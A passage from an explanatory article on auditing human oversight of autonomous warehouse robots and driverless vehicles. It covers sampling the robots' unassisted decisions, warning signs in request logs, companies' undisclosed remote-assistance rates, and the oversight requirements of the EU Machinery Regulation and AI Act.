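The same calculation helps in assessing companies' claims. Nuro reports more than 1.7 million autonomous miles on public roads with no at-fault incidents. Its software and routes have changed since it began testing driverless technology in 2018, but if those miles are treated as one uniform record, they support a rate below about one such incident per 570,000 miles. Motional says remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near miss, but doesn't say how many sessions it has had, so nobody outside the company can calculate a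 limit. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph but has never used it outside training, so the only evidence for its safety comes from tests.

### Sampling the times the robot didn't ask

The request log omits the times a robot should have asked and didn't. The audits that Tesla and May Mobility described to the senator, which cover sessions with a remote operator, also miss these cases, though the companies presumably review unassisted driving in other ways.

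The modulation layer should save a short record of every decision, including those it made without asking a person. Each record should include the sensor readings, the action the robot proposed and how confident it was. Each month, reviewers should judge a random sample of these decisions. They should see only what the robot had measured at the time, because a reviewer who knows that a lift went well is likely to approve of it. They should also count a lift as an error if it needed permission and didn't have it, even if nothing broke.

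Random sampling is inefficient when mistakes are rare. Suppose the robots make 60,000 lifts a month without asking. If reviewers check 300 and find nothing wrong, up to 600 of the month's lifts could still be wrong. It helps to sample more heavily where mistakes are likely, such as lifts just above the confidence cutoff, new types of packaging and the first days after an update.

| Group | Lifts | Checked | Wrong | Estimated wrong lifts in the group |
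|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the cutoff | 3,000 | 300 | 6 | 60 |
| All others | 57,000 | 300 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to 570 |

The reviewers must scale up the mistakes in each group separately. This gives a best estimate of 60 wrong lifts, whereas combining the groups gives six mistakes in 600 checks, or 1%, which would mean 600 wrong lifts if applied to all lifts. The estimate for the second group is still uncertain. Reviewers can narrow the range by tracing damage reports, cleaning jobs and returned goods back to the lifts that caused them, although those records miss any mistake that left no trace.

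A site can also make the robot ask in one of every 500 cases where it would normally act alone. At 2,000 such lifts a day, that adds four requests a day. The supervisor then judges each lift before it happens, so the outcome can't influence the judgment. The site should exclude these requests when it counts needless ones.

### Warning signs in service

Problems that build up slowly often appear first as a pattern in the logs. Such patterns can also have harmless causes, so each one needs checking.

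| Warning sign | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals rise while reading time falls | Supervisors approve out of habit, or the robot's proposals have improved | Wrong approvals on planted requests |
| Many requests arrive together | A lighting fault, new packaging or a software update | What the robots had in common |
| Robots stop repeatedly at one place | A reflective surface, a map error, a blind corner or weak network coverage | The place itself, at the same time of day |
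| Supervisors switch requests off | Too many needless requests, or requests at bad moments | The share of needless requests, and the supervisors' own reasons |

If supervisors approve more requests and spend less time reading them, but still refuse the planted ones, the site can drop some of the robot's questions. If they approve most of the planted requests, asking for permission no longer protects anyone.

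When robots stop repeatedly in one place, staff need to know how many stops to expect there by chance. If the fleet makes 800 stops a day across 200 similar stretches of aisle, the average is four per stretch. Fifteen stops in one stretch in a day would hardly ever happen by chance, so someone should inspect it.

A fall in requests can also be a warning sign. The robots may have learned to handle more on their own, or an update may have broken a trigger. The request log looks the same in both cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to check the sample of decisions the robots made without asking.

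When an audit finds a wrong answer, the site has to decide whether the person or the request caused the error. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires more training. Aurora says its investigations of human error can lead to changes in its tools or procedures. If one supervisor in 20 gets a planted request wrong, more training may help, but if 12 of the 20 do, the site should rewrite the request. Harsh penalties could make supervisors refuse whenever they are unsure, which would reduce wrong approvals but increase wrong refusals.

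### The request rates companies don't publish

Outsiders can check very little of this for driverless vehicles. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles need remote help, for example per mile or per trip, and how often a person's input changes the driving plan, and all seven declined to say.

| Company | Reason |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency varies, and operational details are commercially sensitive |
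| May Mobility | The rate changes quickly, companies don't measure it in a standard way, and it is confidential |
| Motional | None given |
| Nuro | Details could weaken security, compromise privacy or reveal confidential information |
| Tesla | Trade secrets |
| Waymo | Trade secrets that would show competitors its engineering progress |
| Zoox | None given |

Waymo added that requests per mile have fallen considerably over time, but nobody can verify this without the figures. The senator's office argues that lawmakers, regulators and the public need the rates to understand the risks and judge how autonomous the vehicles are.

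May Mobility's point about comparisons has some merit. A car that asks as a precaution will send more requests than one that asks only when it is stuck, and may be safer. If companies had to publish only the request rate, they could make it look better by having their cars ask less often. But that is a reason to agree on definitions and publish several measures together, such as answered requests per 1,000 miles, the share that changed the car's plan, the 95th-percentile response time and the minutes spent standing in traffic. Companies could give regulators commercially sensitive figures in confidence. Aurora offered the senator's office a confidential briefing.

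An outside audit is useful for checking whether a company follows good practice, but it doesn't necessarily show how often its remote agents make mistakes. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance, including a visit of several days to one site, and confirmed that it followed the industry's best-practice guide. Waymo's letter reports no error rate from the audit, and the agent's wrong answer about the Austin school bus came afterwards.

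### What EU law requires

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has a section on supervising autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines with a mode in which they perform all their essential safety functions without constant interaction with an operator. This section would probably cover the warehouse robot, but it doesn't cover driverless cars, which come under separate vehicle law.

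Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and safe positioning. The function must alert the supervisor to present or imminent situations that are dangerous or unforeseen and need intervention. The supervisor may use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only while they can see the machine's movement and working area and its protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. Its control system must also perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor has given the order.

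These rules leave two points unclear for a robot that asks permission. The list of permitted orders doesn't include approving a task, so a manufacturer would have to show that approving a robot's request to lift a box counts as a start order or falls outside the supervisory function. A lost connection might also make the function inactive, in which case the robot may have to stop at once instead of driving to a side bay. Manufacturers should settle both points with whoever assesses the machine before choosing its fallback states.

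Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to a degree that fits the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

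The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 also no longer applies directly to machinery, and the European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The changes have been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

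| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, supervisory function | Autonomous mobile machinery | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Listed uses of AI, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI in certain products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | High-risk AI in machinery | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

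The January 2027 date has no transition period, according to the testing company TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses would cover a software agent that ranks job applicants, but normally not one that updates a web shop.

Neither the section on supervision nor Article 14 sets a maximum response time or a maximum rate of wrong approvals. A manufacturer could comply with the wording by providing a clear screen and a stop button, even if supervisors approve nearly everything they see. Results from planted requests and surge tests would be much better evidence that the oversight works.
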